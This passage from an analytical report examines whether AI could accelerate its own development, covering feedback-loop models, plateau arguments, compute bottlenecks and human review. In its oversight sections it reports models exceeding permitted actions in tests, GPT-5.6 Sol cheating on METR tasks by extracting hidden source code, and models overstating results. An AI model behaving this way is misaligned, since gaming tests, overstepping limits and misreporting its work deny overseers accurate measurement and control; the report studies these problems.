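Each number is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. The first is the same quantity as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

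The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Past data suggest that algorithms have to become roughly 15% more efficient for a model to gain one point. When r is 1, research effort has to grow as fast as the algorithms improve, or progress slows down. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive.

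Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point of model capability has added about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared. If algorithms become twice as efficient, models gain about 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about half. Research effort would have to double for the loop to sustain itself.

This suggests that AI is speeding up its own development but that the speed-up would fade without more people and compute. But the estimate is weak. Two of the authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% depends on productivity reports, which can be unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues find evidence that the figure has been rising.

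The threshold also depends heavily on how fast software is improving. If algorithms are improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, while research effort still triples, r is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to just over 9%. The loop would then already be close to the threshold. At tenfold a year, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already have passed it.

The value of r may also be lower. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less than the calculation assumes. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents.

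Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI is good at improving only some of the algorithms that training depends on. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. The total cost falls quickly at first, but it can't fall below half its starting level, because the other process still costs as much as before.

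An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and that AI may not be much better at other work. In that case, AI research would speed up while most of the economy changed little.

### Software and hardware together

The calculations above hold hardware fixed. A software loop that would fade by itself might keep going if a hardware loop supported it.

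Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8%. This is less than 1%, so software progress would fade on its own. Suppose the same is true of hardware, but that a 1% improvement in either one also speeds up progress in the other by 0.3%. If both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.8% + 0.3% = 1.1%. This is more than 1%, so together they accelerate.

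Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general rule in a 2026 paper on networks of technologies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper's method puts all these effects into a table, with a row and a column for each technology, and calculates a single number for the strength of the whole network (its dominant eigenvalue). Growth accelerates if that number is above 1, and in the invented example it is 1.1.

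The same kind of table can include money. AI companies already spend revenue and investment on more compute, which helps them train better models, and those models attract more revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues focus on the software loop partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

Work that AI can't do weakens all of these loops. As AI labour becomes plentiful, the remaining human tasks increasingly limit progress, and adding AI workers helps less. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* argues that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to make up for this. It also warns that an explosion could take many decades to develop if the links are only just strong enough to produce one.

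The growth model gives a similar result. With λ = 1.03 and β = 1.01, so that r is about 1.02, and the same initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress speeds up but takes about 25 years to become ten times as fast. By then the software would have to be 10^50 times better than at the start, and it would almost certainly have reached some limit long before.

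## What could make progress level off, and what would that mean for oversight?

AI progress could level off because good training data runs short, because today's model designs reach their limits, because chips and electricity can't keep up, or because training never produces research judgment. Some evidence supports each possibility. So far none has visibly slowed the overall trend, though the trend has become hard to measure.

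### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Growth that ends in a plateau usually follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, becomes steep and then flattens. Ord gives the simplest version, the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A is capability, k sets the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the second term is tiny and A grows almost exponentially. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

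Suppose A starts at 1 and would double every year if there were no ceiling:

| Years | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 3.88 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After two years the three curves are within about 3% of each other, too close to distinguish with a typical AI benchmark. After six years the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 still looks exponential. Its yearly gains are largest around year 10, halfway to the ceiling, so progress would feel fastest just before it began to slow.

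World population is a real example of accelerating growth that later slowed. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026 (Thorstad 2024, *Against the singularity hypothesis*). It is actually a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion by 2100.

### Scarce data and weak feedback

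Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. Developers may need more data of a kind they already have, better examples of the same skills, or data on skills that their collection doesn't cover. The first two already reduce the gains from larger pre-training runs somewhat. The third may matter most for RSI. Developers have plenty of code to train on, but very little data that records how a good researcher chooses an experiment or decides to drop one. To get this data, they might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of AI research.

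Data quality may also become harder to improve once AI is better than people. Today developers can pay experts to demonstrate a task, as OpenAI has reportedly done by paying former investment bankers to build financial models for its training data. An AI that is better than any expert has nobody to copy, so it has to construct better examples itself, which takes compute. Training data about new research methods would also be scarce. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote, but none of these would exist for a method that an AI had just invented.

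Forethought thinks these problems would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer are often easier than solving it, so AI can produce training material above its own level. The problems also affect every step about equally. If scarce data made successive steps of 12, 9 and 7 months each 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and progress would still accelerate.

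The second argument works only if the penalty stays about the same. If it grew quickly from one step to the next, the steps could get longer instead of shorter. The post also deals mainly with the period after AI has matched human researchers. It says data shortages could plausibly delay that point, so its conclusion is compatible with progress levelling off before then.

Weak feedback could make progress level off more unevenly. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ord suggests that performance on tasks without such a check may stop improving, even with unlimited compute. AI could then keep getting better at mathematics and programming but not at choosing research directions, which is hard to score.

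### Limits of today's designs

More data and compute may not give AI systems the judgment that makes a great researcher. Anthropic accepts this possibility and says that getting past that limit might require a new design to replace the Transformer. Current models also need far more examples than people to learn a new skill, and they don't keep learning from experience as people do. Ord notes that even an optimal neural network might be far less intelligent than some other kind of system running on the same chips.

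A plateau of this kind would last until somebody found the better design. That could take years, and nobody could predict how many.

Anthropic also gives a reason to doubt that research judgment is special. AI systems once failed at explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and working out what other people believe, but later became good at all three, and research judgment may follow the same pattern. The comparison is weaker if AI systems need to learn judgment from accounts of why researchers abandoned experiments, because people have written very little about that and a great deal about jokes.

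### Chips and electricity

Progress could also slow if the world can't build chip factories, power lines and fast connections between chips quickly enough, or if a sudden shock cuts the supply. Chip research has already become much harder. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but Thorstad cites an estimate that the research behind this doubling became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Transistors are now about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a chip can overheat it.

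A shortage of compute could also slow progress by limiting the growth of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used to take up a small part of training, but since 2024 companies have greatly increased the compute they use for it. If its share was 1%, they could raise it almost a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's measurements from early 2026, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

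These limits seem more likely to slow progress than to stop it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would make effective compute grow about threefold a year if chips and spending stayed the same. Algorithms might improve more slowly without more compute for experiments, but they would probably keep improving.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has a specific target. It is the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He gives five reasons for doubt:

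- **The claim is extraordinary.** An intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. An explosion needs even faster growth, sustained over many rounds, so its supporters need very strong evidence.
- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
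- **One bottleneck is enough.** If nine tenths of a process became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would be only ten times faster.
- **Physical limits intervene.** Energy, money and the laws of physics eventually restrict any rapid growth, as they have with transistors.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs.** Exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

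Thorstad also answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in ability produce large differences in what a designer can build. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the same relationship holds after many rounds of self-improvement.

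That reply seems right. The fifth reason is the weakest on the list, because whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the scale, as Ord showed with ratings. The bottleneck argument is stronger, although a tenfold speedup would still be an enormous change.

But Thorstad's argument gives little reason to expect progress to level off soon. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He also concedes that ideas becoming harder to find may not be a severe problem for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Building AI that could replace most human AI researchers might require only research of that kind.

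### Lambert's "lossy" self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, accepts in his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is becoming central to AI development, and he expects "a year (or more) of rapid progress". But he thinks each round of the self-improvement loop will lose too much to friction for progress to take off, and that in retrospect progress will look more linear than exponential.

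Part of the loss arises because AI can automate only narrow work. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's score on a test, but a leading model has to be good at many things at once. The best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that in post-training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at anything else. He remembers similar excitement when he was a doctoral student about "AutoML", a field that tried to automate the choice of model designs, and says it never changed his job.

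Each added agent also helps less than the last. A researcher can usually find useful work for three or four agents, and some can for thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. If AI systems assigned the tasks instead, they would run into the same problem, because similar models tend to have similar ideas. Finally, people decide who gets the chips, which Lambert considers a smaller source of friction but one that better models can't remove.

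Some of the experiments support Lambert's view. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project soon converged on a few approaches unless people gave them different directions. But since March, agents have become much better at a benchmark for post-training small models. Lambert expected rapid gains there and thinks they are weak evidence about training a leading model, so the gains don't settle the question.

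If AI improved by the same amount every year, its progress would be linear rather than levelling off, and it would still improve a lot over a decade. Lambert and Thorstad argue mainly against runaway acceleration, and neither gives much reason to think that AI will stay near its present level.

### What the trend shows

The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes half the time. METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

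The growth has sped up. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, with a likely range of 104 to 158. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the data because it has seen no sign of slowing. With data from only the early part of the curve, small differences would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

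Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The range for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 61 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored about 17 hours in April, but METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has so few tasks of that length. METR (2026) reported in January that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and that the times for the rest were estimated. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. As Ord points out, even an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, and the AI could still lack creativity or the ability to learn as it worked.

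Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% later in 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

Newer scores continue the trend. The best model in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That is a gain of about 15 points a year, compared with about 17 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores, provided Epoch AI hasn't rescaled the index since. METR's November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,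 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to level off because everything it can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has followed the same kind of curve, and it has "not yet seen that curve bend". This is good evidence about the next year or so, but weaker evidence about the next ten years, because an S-curve would look the same at this stage.

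How developers handled earlier limits perhaps gives more support to Anthropic's view. High-quality internet text was already scarce in 2025, and Forethought thinks progress was slower than it would have been with more text. But developers turned to reinforcement learning and the overall pace held up, though they may not find a replacement every time.

### Mathematics as a test of originality

AI's results in mathematics are strong evidence that it can do more than rearrange what people have already written. Some people expect progress to stall because they think it can't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems, and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The solutions to those open problems can't have been in the training data, though they may combine known methods in new ways, as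 a great deal of good human mathematics does.

The results are weaker evidence about whether AI can direct AI research. A famous open problem has a stated goal, and mathematicians have already decided that it matters. An AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures, because a proof checker or a careful reader can tell whether a proof works. Someone choosing a direction for AI research has neither a ready-made goal nor such a reliable check.

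Skill in mathematics doesn't fully carry over even to programming, where tests can check much of the work. GPT-6 Astra's score of 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index is a record, but Lee reports that it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. When Epoch AI tested leading models on its own work, they still tended to reuse existing ideas. So AI can be original when it has a clear goal and a reliable check. A plateau now seems more likely to come from poor judgment about goals than from a lack of new ideas.

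### What oversight would gain

Anthropic thinks this one of its three futures would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. Testers could study one generation of models thoroughly before the next one made their tests too easy, and legislators could write rules for systems that would still be in use when the rules took effect. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, suggests that a slowdown caused by scarce data could be a good thing.

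Alignment could also keep improving if capabilities leveled off. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond what they were allowed to do when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Astra is also the more capable model. Still, so large a drop suggests that developers could use a few years without capability gains to improve alignment.

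### What would keep changing

If progress leveled off, existing models would continue to spread. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, alter it or remove its safeguards. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. At the end of 2025, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data scored about 145, which closed models had passed in April. If the leading companies stopped improving their models and other developers kept going, open models might catch up in roughly a year.

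Running and training costs would probably keep falling too. If the compute needed to reach a given ability continued to fall threefold a year, after three years a developer could match today's best model with about a twenty-seventh of the compute. Oversight that relies on only a few companies being able to afford such models would gradually stop working.

Even if progress stopped, people could misuse existing models. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Maintainers now struggle to repair flaws as fast as AI finds them. An attacker with an equally capable model could look for the same flaws and would benefit from any delay in repairing them. Businesses have also only begun to use current models' capabilities, so the effects on jobs and the concentration of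 power could grow for years after progress stopped.

### Mistaking a pause for the end

AI progress seemed to level off for about a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then picked up again. The original GPT-4 scored about 126 on Epoch AI's index, and in April 2024 the best score was about 127. (Epoch AI calculated these scores afterwards, and they are uncertain by several points.) Over the next 19 months the best score rose by 27 points. One S-curve had ended, and reasoning models started another. Lambert similarly describes recent AI history as a series of separate surges.

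Faulty measurements can also make progress appear to pause. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The lowest figure alone would suggest that AI had gone backwards since Mythos Preview. METR (2026) explains that the result depends heavily on how it treats these attempts, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes its conclusion that none of the numbers is robust.

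Indexes can also disagree. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 61 points each on its general intelligence index, while Epoch AI's index put Astra four points ahead. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did slightly better on programming tasks while using a third of the tokens. Public scores may also miss progress inside the companies. Metavert reports that in May METR put the time horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and thought the companies' internal models were probably at 16 or more.

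Governments that mistook a pause in progress for its end might cut their testing teams or let emergency powers lapse. Meanwhile, companies could keep buying chips for their existing products. If somebody then found a better design, developers could immediately train it on far more compute than they had when progress stalled, and the first new models might improve on earlier ones by much more than usual.

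## What if AI does most of the work but people and computing power still limit the pace?

If AI does most of the work of building AI, the pace of progress depends mainly on whatever has not sped up. That could be the people who review code and choose experiments, the chips that run those experiments, or the months a training run takes.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster:

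speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that got faster, and s is how many times faster that part became. Suppose a project took 100 hours, and AI now does 90% of the work 50 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 1.8 and the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 11.8 hours, about 8.5 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 10 times.

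Once the automated part is fast, making it even faster helps little. In the example, the company would gain much more by automating half of the remaining 10 hours. At the same 50-fold speed, that would raise the overall speed-up from 8.5 times to 14.5 times.

The law is a useful check on large claims. Anthropic suggests that under partial automation, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would have to produce 100 or 1,000 times as much, so the tasks that still need people could make up at most 1% or 0.1% of the original work. But the same essay describes people keeping the "single-digit fraction of work that is direction-setting". If that fraction is 5%, each person could produce at most 20 times as much. For the larger figures to be possible, AI would have to take over most of the direction-setting too, or the work itself would have to change.

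### Where the formula misleads

A company may well change which tasks it does. It can drop a meeting that existed only to divide up the programming, or stop polishing code that it will run once and delete. The 10 hours then shrink even though nobody works faster. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output is some evidence of this flexibility, since Kwa found that a fixed mix of tasks would have allowed at most a doubling.

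The share of work that AI can do also grows as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency gives more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the set of tasks that only people can do. Efficiency alone eventually reaches a limit like the one in Amdahl's law, but greater capability raises that limit. If people's share of the work fell from 10% to 5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 20 times.

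The formula can also overstate how useful AI is if p is based on the work people do now instead of the work they did before AI. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The old day's work now takes 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8. If the engineer fills the spare 3.6 hours with more coding, the new day's work would take 44 hours without AI, which suggests a speed-up of 5.5, but the extra code may be worth very little. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a set of informed guesses from April, suggests that people who compare the time their current work takes with the time it would take without AI might find a speed-up between 3 and 20. It puts the real gain in engineering productivity at OpenAI and Anthropic at a factor of about 1.6.

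### What slows AI development down

Code review was one of the first steps to fall behind at Anthropic, where engineers began to produce code faster than their colleagues could read it. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day on review would need eight hours to read eight times as much code with the same care. The software that companies share is under strain too. GitHub, where most of the world's programmers store their code, received about a billion sets of changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

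Debugging is now often much faster, but it can still halt a project when the AI gets stuck. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, agents in long unattended runs sometimes reach false conclusions, such as that a task is impossible, and a group of agents may all accept the same excuse. A person who knows little about the project can help substantially just by noticing this, so days of machine work can depend on a few minutes of human attention.

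People also have to choose what to pursue. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can follow up. AI could help rank them, but Claude is still weakest at choosing goals.

The ideas then need testing. Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, for running AI agents and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. A chip can't run an agent and that agent's experiment at the same time, so a company that adds agents without buying chips has less compute left to test their ideas.

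Long training runs also limit the pace. Suppose a company spends nine months on research and three on training. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the cycle falls from 12 months to 3.9, making it about three times faster. However fast the research became, the speed-up could not exceed four times unless the company also shortened the training or improved the model between runs.

These limits don't seem to have stopped progress at Anthropic from speeding up so far. Lorica reports that METR's investigation there found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

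### Can labour replace compute?

If AI supplies plenty of research labour but the number of chips stays the same, progress depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Researchers might design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, but they might also reach questions that they can answer only with large experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same quantity that Kwa used for code and other work. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can overcome a shortage of compute. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and the shortage sets a ceiling. The table shows how much total research effort would grow if labour grew and compute didn't, assuming that the two start out equally important:

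| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 330x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 when compute became cheaper relative to researchers. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that when the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, companies use 2.58% more compute per employee. At that value, labour can replace compute quite easily.

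The second estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

The two estimates differ because they measure compute differently. The first counts the raw amount of computation. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they couldn't replace the experiments with more researchers.

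The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how much OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. It was a third of what OpenAI spent on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The first estimate uses better data, but if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the result. Doing so changed the result completely.

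The most important question in this disagreement is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues find this unclear. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. Whitfill and Wu's conclusion would change only if AI kept getting better at such predictions. A one-time improvement would let a company run a larger number of useful experiments, but those experiments would still need more computing power as models grew.

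Whether a fully automated loop can speed up with a fixed number of chips also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns to research effort, r, only need to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. With a share of 55%, r would have to be above 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If σ is below 1, the loop can keep speeding up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

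### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with plenty of compute, a company may not be able to divide the work among all its AI researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over, and each round depends on the last.

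Two things limit how many researchers can usefully work on AI at any given time. First, some computations can't start until others have finished, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment faster. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Better tools can raise the limit. An early example is Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many agents on one project.

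Whether research can keep accelerating then depends on how fast this maximum rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the usual growth model still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than labour but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

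AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their experiment records immediately, so automation could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But today's copies also think alike, as Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents did. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train more varied copies.

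Researchers have barely studied how fast the maximum rises. Trammell suggests having larger and larger groups of agents work for the same length of time on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work, and researchers could then see whether better coordination tools changed that size.

### How much do faster staff speed up progress?

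In April 2026, Anthropic and Redwood Research gave very different answers to this question. In the survey released with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported being about four times as productive. The company estimated that doubling overall progress through such gains would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Taken literally, this means staff would have to be about 40 times as productive.

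Redwood Research guessed that about 5 times would be enough. Its calculation for a fourfold gain has two steps:

1. Research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the staff do everything four times as fast with the same compute, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.
2. Better algorithms bring about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs bring the rest. The staff speed up only the first part, so overall progress goes ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓, or about 1.76, times as fast.

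For overall progress to double, research would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which requires labour 5.3 times as fast. (Kwa uses the same exponents but gets 3.5 rather than 5.3, because he calculates the speedup needed to double research progress alone.) With Redwood Research's numbers, a 40-fold gain would make AI progress more than five times as fast.

The exponents are guesses, and the required speedup depends heavily on them. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, the staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast, and with 0.3, 21 times as fast. A required speedup of 40 times implies an exponent of about 0.25, just below that range. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a required speedup of about 8 times.

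Part of the dispute may be about what "productive" means. Redwood Research measures a gain by how much faster every employee would have to think, write and hold meetings without AI to be equally useful. By that definition, it guessed, Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, not 4. Ten times 1.55 is about 15, which falls within the plausible range. So if Anthropic's survey greatly overstated the gain, its statement could still be roughly right about how far away a doubling was. The company didn't explain its method well enough for outsiders to know.

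Newer evidence counts against taking the 40 literally. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. If AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, better algorithms must be arriving about two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the labour speedup may now be about 10, as if researchers had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

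These figures are uncertain. By Cotra's method, METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4, would require only about a 2.6-fold gain in labour. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic probably also bought more compute for its faster researchers, which would lower the required gain too. METR (2026) notes that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments, so the staff's figure of 12 may be too high. But all of these corrections move the answer further from 40. Redwood Research's guess looks closer, though nobody has measured the staff's speed-up directly.

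Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration counts only the speed-up that comes from AI, so the total speed-up could be much larger. Kwa gives an example in which compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers about 3.5 times as productive. AI's contribution would only just double the pace of research, but research overall would go about five times as fast, and people who have to keep up with the results would have to keep up with that faster pace.

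### Oversight when review is the slow step

Under partial automation, people still make the important decisions. How much control this gives them depends on how well they understand what they are approving. AI's speed makes it useful, but also makes its work harder to understand.

Automation also makes it more tempting to skip review. Suppose review takes five hours of the earlier project, both before and after AI shortens it from 100 hours to 11.8. Skipping review would have made the original project about 5% faster, but it would make the automated one about 74% faster. A company that competes on speed would then have a much stronger reason to skip review, even though review is as useful as before. Amdahl's law covers only time, so it leaves out the loss of a check on the work.

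A company can lose much of this check even if engineers still approve every change. Suppose one in 200 of an AI's changes contains a serious flaw, and an engineer approves 40 changes a day. An engineer who approved everything without reading it would wrongly approve only about one change a week and might not learn of the mistake for months, so careful reading would bring little visible reward. The AI's own account of its work is a poor substitute. *My picture of the present in AI* says that models tend to overstate their results and play down errors, and that code is now more often poorly understood by everyone, including the AI systems that wrote it.

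As people do less of the research, they may also lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find problems, Chan and colleagues warn. Some Anthropic employees describe early signs of this. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A third regretted that colleagues no longer ask one another for small favours, such as help with a script, because Claude is faster. Those favours also let people see what their colleagues were doing. These are only a few remarks from one company, but engineers who rarely write or fix code will probably get worse at judging it.

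AI can review code too, and as fast as other AI writes it. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught about a third of the past bugs that the company's engineers had missed, which is a good reason to use one alongside human review.

The result doesn't show that AI can replace human review. The test covered only bugs that people had missed, so it didn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch an AI would miss. The AI reviewer also missed two thirds of the bugs in the test. If a company wrote eight times as much code with the same rate of such bugs, and the reviewer caught a third of them, more than five times as many would still get through. If similar models write and review the code, they may also miss the same problems. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

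A company could instead let AI check most changes and save people's attention for those that could do the most harm. Much experimental code is small and self-contained, so a mistake in it does limited damage. Changes to training, evaluations or the systems that monitor agents deserve much closer reading. But someone has to recognise those changes. A small correction to the program that scores a model's work in a practice environment can look like routine maintenance but alter what the next model learns.

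## What if AI builds its successors without people, and how soon could it?

Once AI can do all the work of building its successor, development no longer has to wait for a person to read the code, pick the next experiment or approve the result. It could then go roughly as fast as the available chips allow. Forecasts of when AI could reach this point differ by more than a decade.

### From expert-level AI to full self-building

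Chan and colleagues and Anthropic describe much the same course of events:

1. AI matches expert human researchers at every essential part of the work, including deciding what to try next.
2. The company runs a very large number of copies. A human expert needs decades of education, but a company can copy a finished model as often as its chips allow.
3. The copies look for better algorithms, data and training methods. Their findings make it possible to run more copies, or more capable ones, on the same chips.
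4. The copies train a successor that includes these improvements, and it takes over the research.
5. The rounds repeat. Compute sets the pace, together with how quickly the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. People mostly check the work of a "virtual lab" that AI systems run.
6. The same abilities carry over to other sciences and perhaps to robotics, which could eventually speed up the production of chips too.

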